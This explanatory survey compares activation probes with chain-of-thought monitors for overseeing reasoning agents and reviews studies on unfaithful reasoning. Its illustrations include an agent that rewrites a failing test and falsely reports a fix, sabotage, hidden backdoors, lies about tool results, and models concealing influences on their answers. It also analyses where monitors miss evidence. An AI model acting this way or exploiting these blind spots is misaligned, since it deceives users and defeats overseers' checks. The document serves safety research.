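# Activation probes and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary ways to oversee reasoning models

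## What does each monitor read, and how is it built?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or acts. Developers often run these models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor or web browser. An agent can do damage along the way, for example by sabotaging the project or by cheating on a test and then reporting success. To catch this, developers add monitors, which are separate systems that score the agent's behaviour and raise an alarm when the score is high.

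The oldest kind of monitor reads only the agent's actions. With reasoning models, a second language model can also read the chain of thought (CoT), and is then called a CoT monitor. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers the network computes internally instead of its text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends CoT monitoring alongside existing safety methods, but acknowledges that it misses some misbehaviour and may prove fragile.

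### One step of an agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that mishandles leap years and to get the failing test to pass. The model receives a prompt with the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps. It writes in its reasoning that it cannot find the bug and that rewriting the test to always pass would be quicker. It then calls a tool to overwrite the test file, and the tool returns a message that all tests pass. Later the agent tells the user that it has repaired the function. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend.

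An action-only monitor receives the tool call, its result and the final message. If the model edits a test, that is suspicious but weak evidence of a shortcut, because engineers also edit tests to correct them. A CoT monitor also receives the passage in which the model considers the shortcut, which shows why it edited the test.

A probe reads a language model's activations, also known as hidden states. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises each vector in turn, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector at the word "test" comes to carry information about everything before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The activations are the vectors produced at each layer. A step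 of 1,000 tokens in an 80-layer model produces 80,000 of them, and a probe takes some of these as its input. The prompt, reasoning, tool calls and tool results all go through the network, so a developer can place a probe on any of them.

### Building a probe

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

score = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation vector at one token, w is a weight vector of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the sigmoid maps w · h + b to a score between 0 and 1. In a toy network with three numbers per token, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, −0.4, 1) and b = −1.5, then w · h = 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.5. Adding b gives 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as h extends further along it.

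The values of w and b are learned from labelled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They ran each example through the language model and saved the activations at a layer near the middle. They then adjusted the probe, but not the language model, to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. In the toy case, the penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the example is bad and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if it is harmless. Each update moves w slightly towards h if the example is bad and slightly away from h if it is harmless.

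A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be the property its builder had in mind. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, where they asked GPT-4o to generate conversations in which a model's output could, or could not, lead to serious harm. The first batches relied on words that revealed which group a conversation belonged to. The team reworked the generation process and removed samples that could be classified by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

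Deception is harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) narrow the target to "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. They train almost entirely on cases where the transcript itself shows whether a statement is a knowing falsehood, such as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool call. Many of their 163,016 transcripts follow an honest or deceptive answer with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true in some transcripts and a lie in others, so a probe can't identify lies from the word alone. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, so a reasoning model's text is rather unlike most of the data such a probe is trained on.

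A probe that reads a single token's activation can work only if the network has already gathered the relevant evidence at that token by that layer, and for many properties it has not. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes on the last token consistently did poorly at recognising high-stakes conversations, where the label often depends on the whole exchange. Probes that averaged over all tokens did much better.

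Averaging can hide a short signal in a long text. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 score +8 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.91 and the probe doesn't flag the text. An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens matter. It has two weight vectors, a query q and a value v. The query gives each token a relevance score q · h, a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the probe's output is the weighted average of v · h. For three tokens with relevance scores of 0, 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If their values are −1, 3 and −1, the weighted average is about 2.1, while a plain average is about 0.33.

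Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes still raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Their MultiMax probe keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of its one or more value vectors, so a long stretch of harmless text cannot dilute a short harmful one. A variant averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single stray token has less influence. No pooling rule is best in every case. On McKenzie and colleagues' data, rules based on a maximum came close to averaging on only one dataset, of medical dialogues, and attention did slightly better than plain averaging. Learned pooling also needs enough harmful examples in its training data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a study of probes that transfer between models, found that attention pooling did consistently worse than averaging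 when one class was rare in training.

The choice of layer raises the same problem. McKenzie and colleagues tested candidate layers of Llama-3.3-70B on held-out data and chose the 31st of 80. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead read six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the network's depth, at every token of the final exchange. Their largest design, the axial probe, is a small neural network that alternates between combining information across tokens and combining it across layers. It can add up evidence that is faint at any single point, but it has so many parameters that it needs far more data than a linear probe.

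Hollinsworth and colleagues turn a lie detector into a monitor of actions by interrupting the agent after each tool call with a question, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for. They supply both answers, "Yes" and "No", and take the difference between the probe's scores for the two. "No" is the lie if the agent has just sabotaged something. They report that these probes slightly outscored action-only monitors in simulated sabotage tasks.

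### Building a CoT monitor

A CoT monitor needs no training, only a capable language model and a prompt. The developer pastes in the task and the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results up to the step being checked, then adds instructions on what counts as misbehaviour and how to reply. For example, the developer might ask for a number from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that the agent is working towards something the user did not request, along with the passage that supports the rating. A program extracts the number and compares it with a threshold. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and deployment.

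Hollinsworth and colleagues built their action-only monitors this way, with a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and withheld the agent's reasoning and system prompt from them. For the leap-year agent, such a monitor might score the edited test 40 while a CoT monitor scores it 95, so with a threshold of 60, only the CoT monitor would raise an alarm. McKenzie and colleagues found that their monitors often refused to judge the conversations, so they gave each monitor two possible verdicts, high-stakes and low-stakes, and used the relative probability it assigned to them as the score.

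Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), compare three versions of the same monitor. One reads only the chain of thought, one reads only the actions and final answer, and one reads everything. The first is mainly a research tool for isolating how much the reasoning reveals, and they say they generally use the third in practice. Across their test suite, the monitor that read everything did best, and the one that read only the reasoning clearly outperformed the one that read only the actions and final answer.

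Prompts and thresholds need tuning, and the tuning may not carry over to new data. METR used OpenAI's o3 to detect whether a model had solved a maths problem honestly or had used a planted clue. The detector received the problem, the model's reasoning and its output, but not the model's original prompt, which would have given the clue away. It wrongly flagged 0.05% of honest solutions in the data METR used for tuning, and 3.8% in fresh data that covered more models and deliberately harder cases.

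### Recall, false alarms and rare misbehaviour

Recall is the share of bad cases a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Suppose a monitor gives four bad steps the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless steps the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four bad steps and one of the five harmless ones, so its recall is 75% and its false-positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

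AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so random scoring gives 50% on average. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one bad and one harmless step. The bad step has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 85%.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one step in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which means its AUROC is at least 98%. Over a million steps, it catches 99 of the 100 bad ones but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. For half the alarms to be real, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% without losing recall. AUROC gives little indication of whether that is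 possible, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice.

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe averaged an AUROC above 95% on their development datasets, but in the comparison with language-model monitors it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best language model caught 55%. Half of the cases in those datasets were high-stakes, a far higher share than misbehaviour makes up in ordinary use. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither method could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that a probe could serve as a first filter.

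Guan and colleagues use another measure, recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases the monitor correctly passes. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that guesses at random scores 0.25, and the monitor in the million-step example scores 0.98 however rare misbehaviour is. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. But it doesn't show how many flagged cases would need review, so anyone planning a deployment also has to account for how often misbehaviour occurs.

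### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reports what produced the answer. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can infer some property of the model's behaviour from the evidence it receives. Researchers measure the two differently. In the faithfulness test in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor sees the model's answer and reasoning on one question and has to guess its answer to a slightly altered question. The score is how much the reasoning improves the guess. In the paper's monitorability test, the experimenters change the model's answer by altering its input, and a monitor has to detect the influence from the reasoning.

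METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives an example of a chain of thought that is unfaithful but still informative. A model is given a maths problem it cannot solve, along with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its reasoning, it struggles with the problem, then claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. Although the model made up the dream, a monitor can tell that the answer did not come from working on the problem, because the arithmetic is unrelated to the problem.

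METR's detector caught 99.3% of such clue use, and on average 99% even where the clue was so easy that the model did not need to reason about it in writing. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, all from 2025. Using a clue is only a stand-in for planning something harmful, but the result does refute the strong claim that unfaithful reasoning is useless to a monitor.

According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), readable reasoning is useful only if it reflects the computation the model performed. The failures it lists include post-hoc rationalisation, where the model settles on an answer before writing a justification, and text that supports the computation without describing it. Either would hurt a monitor if the text left no trace of the misbehaviour. But a monitor only has to recognise one property, not explain the whole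 computation, and a partial or distorted account may be enough for that. The usual test of faithfulness plants a hint and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving something out is not the same as misreporting it.

A monitor can also fail when the reasoning is faithful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful chain of thought in French and a monitor that cannot process French. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, offer a more realistic case. Models from the DeepSeek and QwQ families analysed code for security holes, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged the analyses. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference solution. It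 correctly classified 42% of the analyses from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whereas labelling all of them "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, all three jurors accepted a fluent account of a memory error that could not occur.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the DeepSeek model's stated reasoning had any basis in its activations. When they removed the component along a probe's direction, 15 of 59 verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is some evidence that the reasoning step was real, but the difference is small and they don't claim it proves faithfulness. They add that newer models would probably make better jurors.

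In their other experiment, a monitor correctly sorted all 22 cases by whether a false appeal to authority had swayed a model's answer. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the experiment gives no sign that the chain of thought contributed to the monitor's success. Li and colleagues would let a university use this monitor to flag swayed answers from a tutoring system on cases like those tested, but would not let the university present the reasoning to students as an account of how the system reached its answer.

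### What each monitor needs

A probe requires access to a model's activations, which the developer has but customers who use the model over the internet usually don't. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can train a probe on it. Training also requires labelled examples of the property, and a probe usually has to be retrained for each new model because different models don't share the same activation space. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 examples from the intended setting noticeably improved a probe trained on synthetic data.

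A trained probe adds very little computation, because the network already computes the activations it reads. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use about a million times less computation than language-model monitors, while Kramár and colleagues report a saving of more than ten thousand times. The ratio depends on which language model the probe is compared with. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring all traffic with a model as capable as the monitored one could double the cost. This difference is why some developers use a cascade, in which a probe selects the cases that a language model examines.

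A CoT monitor needs the raw reasoning, which many people outside the developer never get. Some providers release summaries instead, and Li and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the hesitations and reversals a monitor would use, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The monitor also has to be capable enough to follow the work, and the security jury was not. However, a developer can have a CoT monitor look for a new kind of misbehaviour by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. The monitor can also quote the passage that led to the alarm, whereas a probe returns a number and someone still has to find out what the agent did.

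## Can activations hold evidence that the written reasoning lacks?

A chain-of-thought monitor can use only what the model wrote down. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much accuracy a monitor could gain by also reading the activations.

### Two ideal monitors

The paper describes a single response with five variables. X is the prompt, Z_T is the written reasoning, and Z_L is the latent path (the internal computations and activations that contribute to the output, O). Y is the property the monitor has to detect, such as whether the agent's code cheats on a test. X affects Z_T, Z_L and O. Z_T and Z_L also affect O, and Y depends on O.

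The CoT monitor sees X and Z_T, while the activation monitor sees X, Z_T and Z_L. Both are ideal, which means that each knows the exact probability of every value of Y given what it sees, and always picks the most probable one. Their accuracies are

Acc⋆(T) = E[max_y p(y | x, z_T)] and Acc⋆(T,L) = E[max_y p(y | x, z_T, z_L)],

where E is the average over responses. Proposition I.6 limits the difference between them:

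0 ≤ Acc⋆(T,L) − Acc⋆(T) ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z_L | X, Z_T)).

The difference can't be negative, because the activation monitor could ignore Z_L and do as well as the CoT monitor. The conditional mutual information on the right, I(Y; Z_L | X, Z_T), measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt and the written reasoning. It is measured in nats. A fair coin flip carries one bit of information, which is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two probability distributions can differ when little information separates them.

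Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent intends to sabotage its task, and only the activations record the result. The agent writes the same reasoning either way, so the ideal CoT monitor can only guess and scores 50%, while the ideal activation monitor scores 100%. The proof works for any Y, including a motive like this one as well as a property of the output. The mutual information is 0.69 nats, so the bound on the gap is √1.39, or about 118 percentage points. The gap for a yes-or-no property can never exceed 50 points, so the bound is informative only when the mutual information is below 0.125 nats. At 0.02 nats, for example, it limits the gap to 20 points.

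If the agent writes down its motive, both monitors score 100%, the activations add no information beyond the text, and the bound is zero.

Most real cases lie in between, and a monitor can be highly reliable only if the text contains nearly all of the evidence. For a yes-or-no property that is equally likely to be true or false given the prompt, Anwar and colleagues calculate that a CoT monitor needs at least 0.12 bits of information from the reasoning to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90%, and 0.92 bits for 99%.

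### Where the hidden coin could be

The sabotage example is harder to construct than it looks in an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that the activations of BERT, an early language model, are a deterministic function of the sentence it processes, so they cannot contain more information than the sentence itself. The same holds for a reasoning model with known weights. Randomness enters when the model samples a token, which then appears in the text. An ideal CoT monitor that knew the weights could rerun the network and recover every activation, so the mutual information in the proposition would be zero.

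The result of the coin flip has to be stored somewhere the CoT monitor can't read. It could be in the weights, if a developer trained two versions of the agent with different motives and the monitor has no information about which one is running. It could also be in a system prompt that the monitor doesn't receive.

For real monitors, how easily the evidence can be extracted matters more than whether it is present in principle. A program's source code determines whether the program has a security hole, but a linear classifier that counts words in the code is unlikely to find it. If a network has already worked out that the hole exists and represents this along one direction in its activations, a linear probe can detect it. The network's computation does not create information in the ordinary sense, but it can make information usable by a limited monitor. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures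 how much usable information a given family of probes gains from a representation beyond a baseline. Anwar and colleagues use a related measure to explain why a real CoT monitor can outperform a real output monitor, even though an ideal output monitor could never do worse.

### Why the theorem does not favour real probes

The activation monitor in the proposition has access to the whole text and every activation, and interprets them perfectly. A real probe is a small classifier that reads only some of the activations and lacks a language model's general knowledge. If an agent switches off logging just before it transfers money, a language model can recognise why that is suspicious. A probe can flag the action only if the monitored network has represented the suspicion, or something close to it, in the activations the probe reads.

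Real CoT monitors also fall short of the ideal. Anwar and colleagues divide the monitors' error into two parts. The information gap comes from misjudging which output the reasoning will lead to, and the elicitation error comes from misjudging whether an output has the property in question. They expect the elicitation error to be larger for current models, which would mean the text often contains evidence that the monitor fails to use. A stronger monitor could then remove some of this error without access to activations.

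*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a case where asking the model worked better than probing it. The experimenters trained probes to predict, from activations at the prompt, which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. Guessing from each ingredient's base rate was right 77.4% of the time. Near the output, a linear probe did 9 percentage points worse than that, and a probe with a small neural network did 1 point better. When the experimenters asked the model about the ingredients, its answers were more accurate than any of the probes. This shows that access to activations doesn't guarantee a better prediction, but leaving out an ingredient is very different from hiding sabotage, and a model with something to hide might not answer honestly.

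A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe gives only a lower bound on the information in a representation, and they recommend using the best-performing probe even if it is complex. A developer has to weigh this advice against the extra training data a complex probe needs.

### The argument that hard tasks force reasoning into text

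*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives a reason to expect much of the important evidence to be in the text. A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, in which information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then becomes part of the input. Suppose a task takes 500 steps, each of which depends on the previous one and uses one layer. An 80-layer model needs at least seven passes to complete it, so at least six written tokens must carry results between passes.

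The paper concludes that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand it by default. The architecture only guarantees that the tokens carry some information. The claim that they carry it in ordinary language is empirical, and rests on the fact that models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies the architectural half of the argument using opaque serial depth, the longest chain of basic operations that a model can perform between two interpretable points, such as two written tokens. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps and adding 1,024 takes ten. The paper calculates upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662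 for the largest. Much of this depth comes from the sums inside matrix multiplications, so it does not represent thousands of steps of thought. The paper also cites a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain planning problems. A model should therefore struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, find that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, and that no such model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000 (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026). Depth would rise sharply in designs that feed vectors back into the network instead of words. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield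 and colleagues note that this still allows a two- or threefold increase over the models just before Astra.

The measure depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's depth at 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts are interpretable, and at 28.6 times if they are not. Depth also doesn't measure how readable the text is. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as text even if training has garbled it, so that developers can calculate the depth before training starts.

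### Necessity and propensity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes between a model that must reason aloud to complete a task and a model that merely tends to. The leap-year agent that rewrote the failing test showed only a propensity to reason aloud, since overwriting a test takes little thought and the agent could have done it without writing down its reasons. An agent that plans a sabotage over many steps and has to keep track of what a reviewer will check may have to write down some of its plan.

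This affects how much a developer can infer from a clean chain of thought. If the misbehaviour requires long reasoning and the text contains none of that reasoning, that is some evidence that the model isn't misbehaving. If the misbehaviour is easy, a clean text is much weaker evidence. The paper leaves open how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity, and whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning at all.

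Anwar and colleagues prove a further limitation of necessity. Suppose an agent has to choose between two algorithms, and a separate coin flip decides whether it adds a backdoor. The agent needs its chain of thought to choose the algorithm, so the text contains one full bit of information about the output but none about the backdoor. In general, a chain-of-thought monitor can outperform a prompt-only monitor only if the reasoning contains information about the output, but that information may be unrelated to the misbehaviour.

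### A test where the reasoning was necessary

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure in practice. They gave models three hard classification tasks: choosing among 10 thyroid conditions based on a patient's record, choosing among 48 diseases based on a medical interview, and guessing which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in based on facts such as height and country. They tested Qwen3-8B and three other Qwen and Gemma models, all with at most 31 billion parameters.

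The chain of thought counted as necessary if the model, when made to answer immediately, gave the target answer (on these tasks, the correct one) with a probability below 1%. This criterion rules out post-hoc rationalisation as an explanation.

To find out what influenced the answers, Bürger and colleagues removed one fact at a time from the prompt and sampled up to 2,000 responses with and without it. Suppose a model reaches the correct diagnosis 50% of the time when the prompt includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If the model would still get 40% right without using that fact, then sex influenced at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%. A language model then judged how often the reasoning used the patient's sex rather than just repeating it from the record. If the reasoning used it in only 2% of correct answers, the monitorability score would be 2/20, or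 0.1, out of a maximum of 1.

On the thyroid task, Qwen3-8B's score was close to zero for two facts, the patient's sex and a field called "query on thyroxine". Sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and the thyroxine field influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never gave either as a factor. On the disease task, the scores for sex and age were also well below 1. The judge agreed with human labels about 93% to 95% of the time, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain results this extreme.

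For one of the thyroid conditions, Bürger and colleagues found that the patient's sex and the thyroxine field influenced the diagnosis mostly through the model's reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention them. To check whether the model had instead taken them into account in a single step at the end, they took reasoning that it had written without one of these facts, found the earliest point at which its preferred answer stopped changing, and froze the text and activations up to there. They then added the fact to the prompt and let the model use it in one forward pass. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

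The results refute the claim that a necessary chain of thought will reveal whatever shaped the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* does not make that claim, and acknowledges that a model may write harmless-looking reasoning on a hard task while leaving out the part that matters. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work where the misbehaviour takes many consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it. They think this was very likely the case in experiments by Scott Emmons and colleagues in 2025, where the reasoning was necessary and monitors caught nearly everything. A coding agent's misbehaviour may not meet that condition, because the agent might need long reasoning to discover that a task is too hard but none to then decide to hard-code the test results.

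The experiment used a patient's sex as a harmless stand-in for a bad motive, and larger models may behave differently. Bürger and colleagues didn't train any probes, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe would have done better. They suggest that the patient's sex may have slightly biased many steps, that the model may have used it implicitly, for instance by applying different normal ranges to men and women, or that the model may have reasoned about it internally without writing that reasoning down. A probe seems most likely to detect unwritten reasoning and least likely to detect a slight bias spread over many steps. Training one would require labels for individual responses, which this method can't supply because it only estimates how often the patient's sex mattered across thousands of responses.

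## What do probes find when the written reasoning is unfaithful?

Several research teams have searched activations for things that the written reasoning leaves out: an answer the model has already reached, an influence on its output, and its classification of the situation as a possible test.

### An answer already settled

A model may keep writing as though it were still working on a question after it has in effect chosen its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this performative reasoning. They studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

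The experimenters cut off each chain of thought at many points and tried three ways of predicting the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, from what came before the cut. An attention probe read the activations up to that point. Forced answering made the model choose a letter immediately, without reasoning further. A CoT monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

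On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later in the reasoning. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's answers were much harder to predict at first. As the reasoning went on, all three methods improved at about the same rate.

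To measure this contrast, Boppana and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning. They define performativity as the average absolute difference between the slopes of the probe's curve and the monitor's. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time throughout, while the monitor's accuracy climbs steadily from 40% to 90%. Measured over the full length of the reasoning, the probe's slope is 0 and the monitor's is 0.5, so performativity is 0.5. If both climb steadily from 30% to 80%, performativity is 0.

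DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227. Because the measure compares slopes, it doesn't capture a constant gap, so a probe that always stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor would score 0. The result also depends on the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it to reply "N/A" when in doubt, and a monitor more willing to guess might have caught up sooner.

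The low performativity score on GPQA-Diamond probably didn't come from a poor probe. Forced answering, which requires no training, gave almost the same score for DeepSeek-R1 when compared with the monitor, 0.010. Probe quality was a concern because the team trained its probes on MMLU and applied them to GPQA-Diamond unchanged, and the DeepSeek-R1 probe's accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. A probe that transfers badly could miss an answer the model has already reached.

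Linear probes failed to predict DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers. The best one was right 32% of the time, when chance was about 28%. The model doesn't store its answer at every token, so a probe that reads a single token's activation usually misses it.

An attention probe is flexible enough that it might be working out the answers itself. As a control, the team trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. They conclude that the real probe reads out information the model already has. The control only weakly supports this, because a probe trained on random labels has nothing to learn and would fail whether or not the real probe was solving the questions. The results by layer are more convincing. In DeepSeek-R1, probes did poorly on the early layers and well from about layer 20, although the question passes through all of them. If the probe were solving the questions itself,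 the early layers should have given it much of what it needed. The evidence from GPT-OSS is less clear, since probes on its first few layers also had some success.

The gap also grew with model size. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Probe accuracy averaged over the whole response was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model, and 88% for DeepSeek-R1. Larger models can probably answer more of the questions without working them out in writing. If so, a question that one model has to reason through may produce performative reasoning in its successor.

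Not all of the text was for show. The monitor also marked the steps where a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses had 2.0 such steps per hundred, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. If models wrote "wait" merely out of habit, such steps should have been just as common in both groups.

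So backtracking in the text is modest evidence of real uncertainty. According to the paper's abstract, these turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, which is a much stronger claim than a twofold difference. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the size of the window. A monitor therefore can't assume that "wait" marks the moment the model's belief changed.

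Settling on an answer early is not misbehaviour. The probe's main advantage in this experiment was that it identified the answer sooner than the monitor, which could usually identify it too by the end of the reasoning.

### An influence the reasoning does not mention

The gap is more serious if the text never includes the information the monitor needs. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this with three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They asked each model a multiple-choice question first without a hint, then with hints pointing to each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a formatting tag that marked one option as correct.

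Suppose a model answers A without a hint. If it switches to B when the hint points to B, its reasoning counts as motivated, because it supports an answer the model would not otherwise have given. If the hint points to A and the model answers A, the response counts as aligned. The final answer matches the hint in both cases, so the monitor has to determine whether the hint changed the answer. If the model still answers A when the hint points to B, it is resistant, which is clear from the answer alone.

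Mirtaheri and Belkin used a non-linear probe called a recursive feature machine. The probe classifies a new case by comparing the case's activations with those of labelled cases, and it learns over several rounds which directions in the activations to weight most. It beat linear probes in most of their tests, although linear probes did better on Llama once the reasoning was complete. The CoT monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which received the hinted prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of how the hint worked.

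A probe applied at the end of the reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses much better than the monitor did for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly better for Llama. A probe applied before the model had written anything did about as well as the monitor, which had read the whole response. When the early probe had to distinguish motivated cases from both resistant and aligned ones, its AUROC was between 65% and 82%, which is well above chance but too low for the probe to be used on its own.

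The experimenters kept the training and test questions separate so the probe couldn't rely on memorised questions. For the expert and tag hints, they also removed every response whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". This stopped the probe from picking up an admission in the text, but it also removed the cases a CoT monitor would find easiest. The probe also had the advantage of learning from thousands of labelled examples with the same kinds of hint, while the monitor was a small model working from instructions. A stronger monitor might close part of the gap.

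Each question appears with every option hinted, so the same question can produce both motivated and aligned responses, and a probe couldn't distinguish them just by question difficulty. But among responses that follow the hint, the motivated ones are by definition those where the hint differs from the model's own answer. A probe could therefore do well by finding both answers in the activations and comparing them, without detecting rationalisation. Such a probe would still be useful when there is an explicit hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin say researchers still need to test whether the results carry over to subtler kinds of bias.

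*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines how often models fail to mention a hint that influenced their answer. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint, which produced about 35,000 responses. In 10,506 of them, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words that would acknowledge the hint, such as "professor" where the hint was a professor's opinion.

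| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| **Reasoning does not** | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

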